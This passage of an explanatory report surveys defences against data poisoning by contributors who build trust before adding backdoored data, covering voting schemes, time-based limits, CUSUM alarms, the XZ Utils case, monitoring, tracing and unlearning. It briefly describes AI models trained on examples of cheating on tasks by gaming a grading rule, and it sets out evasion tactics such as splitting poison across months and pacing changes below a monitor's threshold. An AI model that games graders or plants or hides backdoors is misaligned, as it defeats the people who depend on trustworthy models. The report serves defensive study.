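Each source's allowance is *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake identities the operators want to withstand and *c* is the total damage they will tolerate from them. To keep ten identities from doing more than 1 point of damage in total, each gets an allowance of 0.1.

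This directly counters trust grooming because, however long the clean phase lasts, the attacker can do no more harm than the help they have already given, plus the allowance. According to Resnick and Sami's summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

However, the limit applies to the net result, and a loss can matter more than the gains that offset it. Rita could gain three points from dozens of unimportant films and use them all on one that a studio badly wants to promote. Similarly, Dana's 10,400 useful emails might earn enough credit to offset ten false labels many times over, if the volunteers measured both by their effect on average accuracy.

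The limiter also needs a reliable later check on whether each contribution helped. Tom provides one by rating the film himself. In the phishing dataset, a bank could sometimes confirm that an email was fraudulent, and the volunteers could then credit whoever had labelled it correctly. Most data never gets this kind of confirmation. A company could train a filter with and without Dana's week-53 batch and compare the two on held-back emails, but those emails don't contain the trigger. The batch's 190 good emails might even earn her credit. Expert reviewers could check the batch instead, but a payload they failed to recognise would again count in her favour.

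Resnick and Sami measure only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, and they list its effect on later predictions as unfinished work. This is a further problem because poisoned training data does its harm only after a model has trained on it.

Where the check exists, the limiter wastes much less honest work than a fixed cap. It ignores part of what newcomers contribute, but Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from an honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*, however many items that person rates. With *c* at 1, preparing for 1,000 fake identities instead of ten only triples this bound. Resnick and Sami also proved that no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better, because a lucky guesser can't be told apart from an expert until many ratings have come in. No useful system of this kind can therefore withstand unlimited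 fake identities.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* studies communities whose members repeatedly choose whether to deal with each other. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member, and the worst-case loss per member doesn't depend on the size of the community. Its motivating example is a game in which players can barely tell when someone has done them a favour. Volunteers who can't tell whether a batch helped are in a similar position, but the result is about dealings between people and doesn't directly apply to training data.

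### One source, one vote

Partition voting needs no later check and doesn't use contributors' records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a version in which a developer splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based on the example's contents, so an attacker's additions can't move anyone else's data to a different part. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only the model trained on that part, which changes at most one vote on each input.

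When a vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. A prediction therefore survives any set of added or removed examples up to this number:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 38 of 51 models classify an email as phishing and 13 classify it as legitimate, the gap is 25, so adding or removing up to 12 training examples cannot reverse the majority answer, whatever the new examples contain. Swapping a clean example for a poisoned one counts as two changes. When the gap is even, the rule for breaking ties can lower the limit by one.

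Splitting the data into more parts forces an attacker to change more votes, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on two sets of small images. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed training images that the predictions for at least half of the test images could withstand.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
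|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, as the vote was wrong on most images |

Models can learn digits from 50 examples, so the vote stays accurate. Photographs take more examples to learn, and splitting the data into more parts made the CIFAR-10 models less accurate and less robust. Still, if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

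Less accuracy is lost when defenders can trust the examples and doubt only the labels. Each model can then train on all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's vote on CIFAR-10 was 89 per cent accurate, and its predictions for half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. This defence would suit a case like Dana's, where the attack used false labels, but the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can also alter the examples.

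The ordinary CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only nine changes, so it doesn't protect against a contributor who sends ten poisoned examples, let alone 250. Assigning examples to parts by source fixes this. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does so for federated learning, where one malicious client can poison as much of its own data as it likes. The server assigns each client to a group by its user ID, which can't change after registration, and each group trains its own model. One client can then corrupt only one model's vote. With 500 groups and 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, the system was guaranteed to classify at least 81 per cent of MNIST test images correctly, whatever the attack.

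The same division would work for a dataset, as long as someone has recorded who sent each example. Dana would have one vote in her first week and one in her 53rd, whether she sent ten emails or ten thousand. But contributors don't send equal amounts. If one vendor supplied half the data, one model would train on that half and the others would have to share the rest.

Voting also works against backdoors, provided the trigger does not fool a model that never trained on the poison, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. Models not trained on Dana's emails should be unaffected by the odd phrase in the footer and vote as usual.

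### Voting with language models

Language models are harder to protect this way because each token they write depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. Unpoisoned models may also split their votes between different wordings of the same answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token, or on short phrases, before any of them continues.

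Their largest test was choosing the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. The vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or half a per cent of the data, to make the vote choose a different tool. If all of a source's examples went into the same part, the same vote would withstand corrupt data from up to 248 sources.

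Training and setting up all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would need much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked a vote of 20 models by poisoning 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than any guarantee could cover. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and 5.7 per cent of the time against the vote, so voting can help even without a guarantee.

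All these models start from the same base model, so poison that entered during pre-training would reach every model that votes. Almost no developer could train hundreds of large language models from scratch on separate data, so for now the method protects only fine-tuning. Narang and colleagues' consensus method is also for fine-tuning. It needs only one model to answer users, but it has been supported only by experiments and offers no guarantee.

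### Limits based on time

Dividing data by source fails against someone with many identities. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit attacks by time. An attacker can pose as many users or keep posting poison online, but can't go back and start earlier. Each example gets a "birth date", the time it became available for collection, and they assume that attackers can't set this date directly. The date the volunteers received an email meets that assumption, unlike a date that Dana typed in herself.

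They describe an attack with two numbers, both counted in periods such as months:

- earliness = last period of data collection − period of the earliest poisoned example + 1
- duration = period of the latest poisoned example − period of the earliest + 1

If the poison arrived only in March and collection ended in June, the earliness is 4 and the duration is 1.

The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model in every period on the data from the last *n* periods, and the latest *k* models vote. Suppose each period is a month, *n* is 2 and *k* is 5. In June, the voters are the models trained on January–February, February–March, March–April, April–May and May–June. If all five would classify an email the same way without poisoning, the outcome depends on how many of them trained on poisoned months.

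| Months with poison | Earliness | Duration | Models that trained on poison | Is the answer safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 2 | 2 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| April to June | 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 | No |
| March | 4 | 1 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| March and April | 4 | 2 | 3 of 5 | No |

The five models therefore tolerate any attack with an earliness of up to 2 periods or a duration of 1 period, however many poisoned examples it contains.

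Wang and Feizi's theorems extend this to non-unanimous votes. An attack with an earliness of *τ* can affect only the latest *τ* models. The answer is safe if, among the older models, the winner leads every rival by at least *τ* votes, or *τ* + 1 if a tie would go to the rival. An attack with a duration of *τ* can affect up to *τ* + *n* − 1 models in a row, because poison from one period enters *n* models. For the answer to be safe, the winner must then lead by at least that many votes among the remaining models, wherever the affected run begins.

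The method was tested on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published from February 2012 to December 2017. The language model RoBERTa turned each headline into numbers, and a small classifier was trained each month to predict the category from them. The test covered the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, and for each month the classifier was trained only on earlier ones. The baseline classifier, trained on just the latest of those earlier months, was right 54.09 per cent of the time.

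With 24 monthly models voting, accuracy fell only slightly. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the answer was provably safe against attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months before collection ended, or that lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi calculated these limits from the votes of models trained on clean data, without running any attacks.

The loss of accuracy was small partly because of the choice of data. News changes so quickly that training on 12 months of it gave slightly worse results than training on one. In the travel category, however, accuracy rose from 52 per cent with one month of data to 62 per cent with 12. Models that each learned from one or two months would lose more accuracy on a dataset where old examples stay useful.

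A developer who retrains every month anyway needs little extra training, because the old models can serve as voters. Running them also takes little extra compute if they share most of their parts, as the headline classifiers shared RoBERTa. But poison in the shared part would again reach every voter.

### When the clock starts

Wang and Feizi's definitions make their guarantee hard to apply to trust grooming. They compare the poisoned training set with the one developers would have collected without an attacker, and they count everything the attacker inserted as poison. By that definition, Dana's 10,400 good emails are also poison. Her attack therefore began in week 1 and lasted more than a year, which is too long for the guarantee to cover even if all 24 monthly models agree. An attacker could escape the guarantee by contributing good data for long enough before adding any bad data.

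The proofs support a more useful reading, because they depend only on which periods differ between two training sets. Wang and Feizi note that the theorems hold whether or not the starting data is clean. A defender can therefore use as the baseline the data that would have arrived if Dana had sent an honest batch in week 53. The actual training set differs from that baseline only in week 53, so the attack's duration is counted from the flip and equals 1.

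The guarantee then becomes that the vote gives the answer it would have given if Dana had stayed honest, which may differ from the answer it would have given if she had never joined. The companies want this because her first year of emails improved their filters.

If Dana leaves after the flip and the baseline assumes she would have stayed, every good batch she no longer sends counts as data the attacker removed, so the attack's duration grows every month. The theorems allow any baseline, so the defender can avoid this by choosing one in which she sends an honest batch in week 53 and then leaves.

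This reading also covers a payload that needs the clean data to work, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, because only the models that trained on the payload can combine the two. It doesn't help if the supposedly clean phase already contained poison. If a boiling frog attacker adds a little poison every month for ten months, the attack counts as starting in the first month.

With five models that each train on two months of data, Dana's payload would reach two of them, and the other three could outvote those two. Six months after the flip, neither poisoned model would still be voting, so the backdoor would disappear even if nobody had found it. But Dana could defeat a vote among only five models by sending five of the emails in the last week of one month and five in the first week of the next, because the poison would then reach three models. The volunteers can make this attack harder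 by using more models and training each on a single month.

### Many identities and lone witnesses

Dividing the data by source and dividing it by time protect against different attacks. An attacker who has groomed three accounts and starts sending poison from all of them in the same week could capture three of five source-based votes, but the poison would fall within one time period. A single account that sends poison for a year can win the vote between monthly models but never controls more than one source-based vote. To beat both defenses, an attacker needs many accounts and many months of poison, which gives reviewers many more chances to notice.

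Requiring a good record is still useful here. If a pipeline accepts data only from sources with six months of good work, an attacker has to do another six months of good work under another name to gain each additional vote. AI will probably reduce the effort this takes.

These ceilings may be hardest on honest people who know something that nobody else does. Suppose a new type of phishing email reaches only one contributor in its first week. Under source-based voting, one model learns about it and the others outvote that model, just as they would outvote a backdoor. The volunteers can make an exception for those few emails, whoever sent them, by having several people examine them in full and then adding them to every part of the data.

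## How can a flip be noticed, traced and undone?

Caps and votes can limit what a payload does, but they don't find it. A long clean phase makes finding it easier in one respect, because it gives defenders a record of the source's normal data. By week 53 the volunteers have 10,400 of Dana's emails and have read 5,460 of them. They can compare a new batch with those emails on anything they can count, such as typical length, kinds of sender, or how often the labels disagree with the filter already in use. If Dana had sent poison in her first batch, they would have had no earlier emails of hers to compare it with.

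Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that a malicious server that must behave well at first to pass early checks leaves an honest record a monitor can use later, while one that attacks immediately may contaminate the record.

### A monitor that learns from the honest period

Rostamzadeh and colleagues' experiments, from August 2026, concern tools that AI agents use, not training data. An agent worked through a task by calling a tool on an outside server up to 15 times. The server gave true results for the first few calls and then began altering them. The experiments used 360 tasks, in areas such as financial analysis and browsing, and six models acted as the agent. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false result.

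A monitor that learned only from the honest calls in the same session reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent. It blocked a result if, for example, a field that had always been filled was empty, or a number lay far outside the earlier range.

| What the server did after turning | Success without the monitor | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed results, such as "in stock" to "out of stock" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
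| Shifted the data a little further with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Left out notes on how to handle private data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Gave true data about the wrong company or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Returned nothing | 94–100%, depending on the model | 94–100% |

The last two rows account for much of what remains. When a server returns nothing, the monitor detects this but can't supply the missing data, so the agent still fails its task. This matters less for a dataset, since volunteers who reject a suspicious batch lose only that batch. The wrong-company attack is more worrying because its data is genuine and consistent, so it looks like the honest results before it. Clean-label poison raises the same problem.

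The monitor also did badly on software repositories, where the success rate fell only from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the results, which make it harder to establish what is normal. A contributor who sends many kinds of email would likewise be harder to monitor than one who sends only fake bank notices.

On average, the monitor wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of honest results. A similar monitor for the volunteers' weekly batches would flag an honest contributor about four times a year. Reading those four batches in full would take about six extra hours, compared with 87 hours to read everything. That would be a reasonable amount of extra work if the monitor caught attacks like Dana's, but nobody has tested one on a dataset.

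Rostamzadeh and colleagues believe that the honest calls made the agents less suspicious, but they report no comparison with servers that cheated from the first call. They also didn't test attackers who adjust their pace to the monitor, and they warn that a patient attacker could keep each step too small to trigger it.

Official advice may make gradual attacks easier to overlook. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners say that slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This may usually be true, but an attacker who knows the rule has a reason to go slowly.

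### Adding up small signs

One bad batch can be bad luck, and a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) helps distinguish bad luck from a lasting change. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) dates the method to 1954 and traces this kind of monitoring to quality control in factories.

Suppose a company checks 1 per cent of a vendor's submissions and normally rejects one in 100 of the items it checks. It wants an alarm if that rises to five in 100. The company keeps a running total for the vendor, starting at zero, and adds a score after each checked item:

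- rejected item: ln(0.05 / 0.01) = +1.609
- accepted item: ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.0412

Each score is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that result would be at a rejection rate of 5 per cent than at 1 per cent. If the total drops below zero, the company resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, in this example ln 1000, or 6.91. Five rejections close together set it off, but 39 accepted items cancel out one rejection.

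After the rate rises to 5 per cent, the total grows on average by

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.0413

per checked item. It therefore takes about 6.91 / 0.0413 ≈ 167 checked items to reach the threshold. Since the company checks only 1 per cent of what arrives, the vendor will have sent about 16,700 items by then.

CUSUM suits trust grooming because its total can't fall below zero, so a source with a perfect year behind it has no more credit than a newcomer. Under the Beta score without forgetting, it took 201 bad batches to cancel the credit from 200 good ones.

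The threshold controls how often honest vendors cause false alarms. With a threshold of ln 1000, an honest vendor causes at most one false alarm per 1,000 checked items on average, which may be too many for a company with many vendors. Raising the threshold to ln 100,000 makes false alarms about 100 times rarer, while the delay grows only from 167 checked items to 279.

Wang and Xie also give a lower limit on the delay, which no method can beat by much when false alarms must be very rare. The limit depends on how much the results differ before and after the change, so to catch a flip sooner, the company must check more items or measure something that changes more.

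A delay of 16,700 items is too long to stop backdoors like those in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, which needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If poison causes all the extra rejections, about 4 per cent of the vendor's items are poisoned, so 250 of them would arrive within 6,200 submissions and about 670 by the time of the alarm. To get the alarm by the 250th, the company would have to check 2.7 per cent of submissions instead of 1 per cent. This assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they open.

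Dana's attack is over even sooner. In week 53 the volunteers read ten emails, and at least five would have to be poisoned to set off the alarm from zero. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000.

A program that checks every email would do better. Suppose the volunteers run each batch through last month's filter and count the mismatches between its labels and the contributor's. If an honest batch has two mismatches and the filter catches all ten of Dana's phishing emails, her batch has 12. The total would reach at least 11.6 by the end of the batch, well above the threshold. But the most useful honest emails are those the current filter gets wrong, so a contributor who finds a new kind of phishing would also set off the alarm.

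None of this works if the payload doesn't change what the defenders measure, as when reviewers recognise none of the poison. In Zeng and colleagues' study, inspectors recognised fewer than 14 per cent of clean-label poisons. Even at 14 per cent, the vendor's flip would raise the rejection rate only from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. The CUSUM total tends to fall whenever the rate is below 2.5 per cent, so any alarm would be due to chance. The company could run a second CUSUM set to detect a rate of 1.5 per cent, since Wang and Xie describe running several at once for changes of unknown size, but it would need about 6,300 checked items.

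### What a contributor's history can reveal

Defenders can also look at how a contributor gained influence, which doesn't require them to recognise the payload. In *Beneath the Mask*, the security engineer Ruby Nealon tested whether public records could have singled out Jia Tan, the persona behind the XZ Utils backdoor. Nealon collected the contribution history of XZ Utils and 19 other projects, all related to a program that most Linux systems run, and searched it for two patterns.

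The first pattern was accepting one's own proposed changes soon after joining, without anyone else's review. Of the 1,996 people who had proposed a change, 40 had accepted at least one of their own without review. Nealon then left out people who had taken two years or more to do so, people who had joined more than four years earlier, and a few odd cases. Four people remained, including Jia Tan. The second pattern was making more than 5 per cent of a project's changes while being present for less than 20 per cent of its history. With the same four-year limit, four people fit this pattern.

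One honest person appeared in both lists, so the two searches found five honest people and one attacker.

| Person | Time until first unreviewed change of their own | Share of changes, and of the project's history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 17.4%, 12.5% | The attacker |
| A | 2 months | 6.9%, 4.7% | Took over the project after meeting the previous maintainer |
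| B | 7 months | Not on this list | Had contributed for years under another email address |
| C | 20 months | Not on this list | Used the same company's email domain as the maintainer |
| D | Not on this list | 7.2%, 16.7% | A listed maintainer |
| E | Not on this list | 18.4%, 18.3% | A listed maintainer and long-term contributor |

Jia Tan is not the most extreme person in either list. Person A gained the power to skip review much faster, and person E made a larger share of their project's changes. The others were cleared by evidence from outside the contribution record, such as a meeting or an employer. Jia Tan had no such evidence, but neither do many honest volunteers, and Nealon warns against assuming malice because someone uses an alias.

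Five innocent people out of about 2,000 is a manageable number to investigate. But Nealon set the limits after seeing the results and knowing who the attacker was, so a search without that knowledge would probably be less precise. The sample is also small. If the same rate held elsewhere, a search across 1,000 projects would turn up about 260 honest people and perhaps no attackers.

A search of this kind could in principle have flagged Jia Tan early, because they first accepted their own change in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor. For a dataset, the search would measure how quickly a contributor reached light review and how much of the data they supply. Dana might well appear on the list, along with every other keen volunteer. The volunteers could then read more of the listed people's batches for a while and ask where their data comes from, which would be little trouble for an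 honest person.

### Precautions that need no suspicion

Many useful precautions apply to everyone's data, so nobody has to suspect Dana first. The NSA's May 2025 guidance, written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, covers most of them. In March 2026, New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries published guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It adds to the 2025 document and still refers readers to it for data security.

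Both documents advise organisations to use data from trusted or reputable sources. This helps against unknown sources but gives no protection against one that built its reputation in order to exploit it. The documents' more specific measures are more useful against this attack.

**Fixed versions.** A company that records the hash, or fingerprint, of every dataset it trains on can later prove exactly which data a model saw. NSA recommends that curators publish a hash for each item and that users discard any download that doesn't match. This stops someone from replacing data after its release. The agencies cite research in which buying enough expired web domains to poison a well-known image dataset this way cost as little as $60. But NCSC-NZ notes that a matching hash can't reveal poison that was there before publication. Against trust grooming, fixed versions help mainly by showing reviewers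 what is new and needs reading, and by preserving an older copy to return to.

**A record of every change.** NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person sign their revisions, and keeping the history in a ledger where entries can be added but not edited or deleted. If the ledger fails its integrity check before a training run, the developers should stop and audit the whole database. These safeguards matter most when an attacker becomes a maintainer, because someone who can rewrite the data might otherwise rewrite the record of who supplied it. The phishing volunteers could start with a table listing each email, its sender, the date it arrived and any later changes to its label, which would answer most of their questions after an attack.

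NCSC-NZ recommends a holding period for outside data, which is kept on an isolated system and tested before use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of changes to the guidance, lists this as a new section. For sites like Wikipedia, NSA suggests a related measure, freezing edits for long enough to review them before each copy of the site is published. Wikipedia publishes copies twice a month at known times, so someone could make harmful edits just before a copy and leave editors no time to reverse them. Researchers estimated that this could affect as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. For the phishing dataset, a freeze would remove the advantage of sending a payload on the last day before companies download the data.

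The right length for the hold depends on how fast the volunteers can notice a problem. The CUSUM alarm needs about 167 checked emails, which takes 17 weeks at ten emails a week and about four weeks at 40. A shorter hold would release some of the poison before the alarm. A long hold delays the recent examples that a phishing filter needs.

Holding data back also helps only if somebody examines or uses it in the meantime. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a test version of Linux. If everyone had waited 60 days to install the new release, nobody would have noticed the slow logins during the wait. The volunteers could get a similar early test by training a trial filter on the held data and checking its mistakes before releasing the batch.

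**Fresh review of updates.** The trial filter should train on the new batch together with the existing data, because a harmful batch can look harmless when tested alone. Clarke and colleagues showed this in a further experiment, with examples of an AI model cheating on small tasks by satisfying the grading rule instead of doing the work. Each example came with an instruction that asked for the cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, little more than the 4.3 per cent of an untrained model, so a quarantine test on the bad examples alone would have found almost nothing. When the examples made up a fifth of a set that also included ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under that instruction but stayed at 4.5 per cent under an ordinary one.

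This result also casts doubt on the NSA guidance's recommendation to add more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from different sources. For the volunteers, this could mean deleting email footers, which would remove Dana's trigger phrase but also some of the clues that a filter uses to recognise phishing.

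### Finding everything the source supplied

Suppose a volunteer notices the odd phrase six months after week 53. The volunteers first need to list everything Dana sent and any labels she changed on other people's emails, because searching only for the phrase would miss a second payload with a different trigger. They also need to check accounts that vouched for her or sent similar emails.

The volunteers then have to decide how much to remove. Deleting all of Dana's data is safest but loses more than 10,000 good emails. They can keep most of those by deleting only what arrived after the flip, but then they need to know when it happened. When a CUSUM alarm goes off, the best estimate of when the change began is the last time the total stood at zero. This estimate comes from a sample, so the volunteers should set the cutoff somewhat earlier. They should also reread older emails before keeping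 them, because an attacker may have prepared the payload during the supposedly clean phase.

The number of affected models grows with every month of delay. After six months, a company that retrains monthly has trained six filters on the poisoned data, and may have used one to label examples for another product. NSA advises developers to track which training data went into each line of models, including models built on other models. NCSC-NZ recommends an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components, and an incident response plan. The volunteers could help by recording who downloads which version, though people who copy the dataset from elsewhere will not appear in those records.

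Sometimes a company sees its filter misbehave without knowing whose data is responsible. If the dataset has 200 contributors, the company could retrain the filter without half of them, see whether the fault disappears, then split the half responsible and repeat. Narrowing the search to one person takes about eight rounds, which is feasible for a mail filter that trains in an hour but not for a large language model. The search assumes that a single source caused the fault. It can also point to the wrong half, because Clarke and colleagues found that leaving out clean data can weaken a backdoor too.

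Companies may also misidentify the cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that consult a shared store of documents. In their opening example, someone uploads a false compliance policy, and the agents start to include customers' ID numbers in reports. The company assumes the model is faulty and retrains it, but the fault comes back because the document is still in the store. The researchers applied an existing diagnostic method to 64 failures caused by planted documents, and it wrongly attributed every one to the model. Their own test identified the responsible document in 87.5 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. These figures concern stored documents, not training data, but the same mistake is possible with a dataset. If a company retrains its filter before the volunteers have removed Dana's emails, the backdoor will come back.

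### Removing the influence

The quickest fix is to restore the last filter trained before week 53. The company can do this within minutes if it kept the old model, and it can meanwhile send any message containing the phrase to a person for review. But the old filter has not been trained on six months of new phishing, and it is safe only if the company has dated the flip correctly.

The proper remedy is to retrain on the current dataset without Dana's contributions. With a complete record of who supplied what, the volunteers can produce that dataset in an afternoon. If the company uses source-based voting, it needs to retrain only the one model that learned from Dana's data. Afterwards it should test the new filter on messages with the phrase, though passing doesn't rule out other triggers that nobody has found.

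Retraining a large language model can take months, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model "unlearn" part of its data. By the usual standard, the result should behave like a model that never trained on that data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", calls poisoning an especially demanding test of this standard. A model can stop repeating a text and still keep a habit that the text taught it. The paper cites a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the data to be forgotten was all poison. Existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model.

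The unlearning methods in those tests received the poisoned examples, which the volunteers may not be able to identify. They could ask the developer to unlearn everything Dana sent, but that could remove useful knowledge and still leave the backdoor.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) demonstrates an attack that exploits unlearning. The attacker poisons a model during training, then activates the backdoor by having the developer unlearn ordinary, unpoisoned examples. A departing contributor's request to delete their data therefore needs the same scrutiny as a new batch of data.
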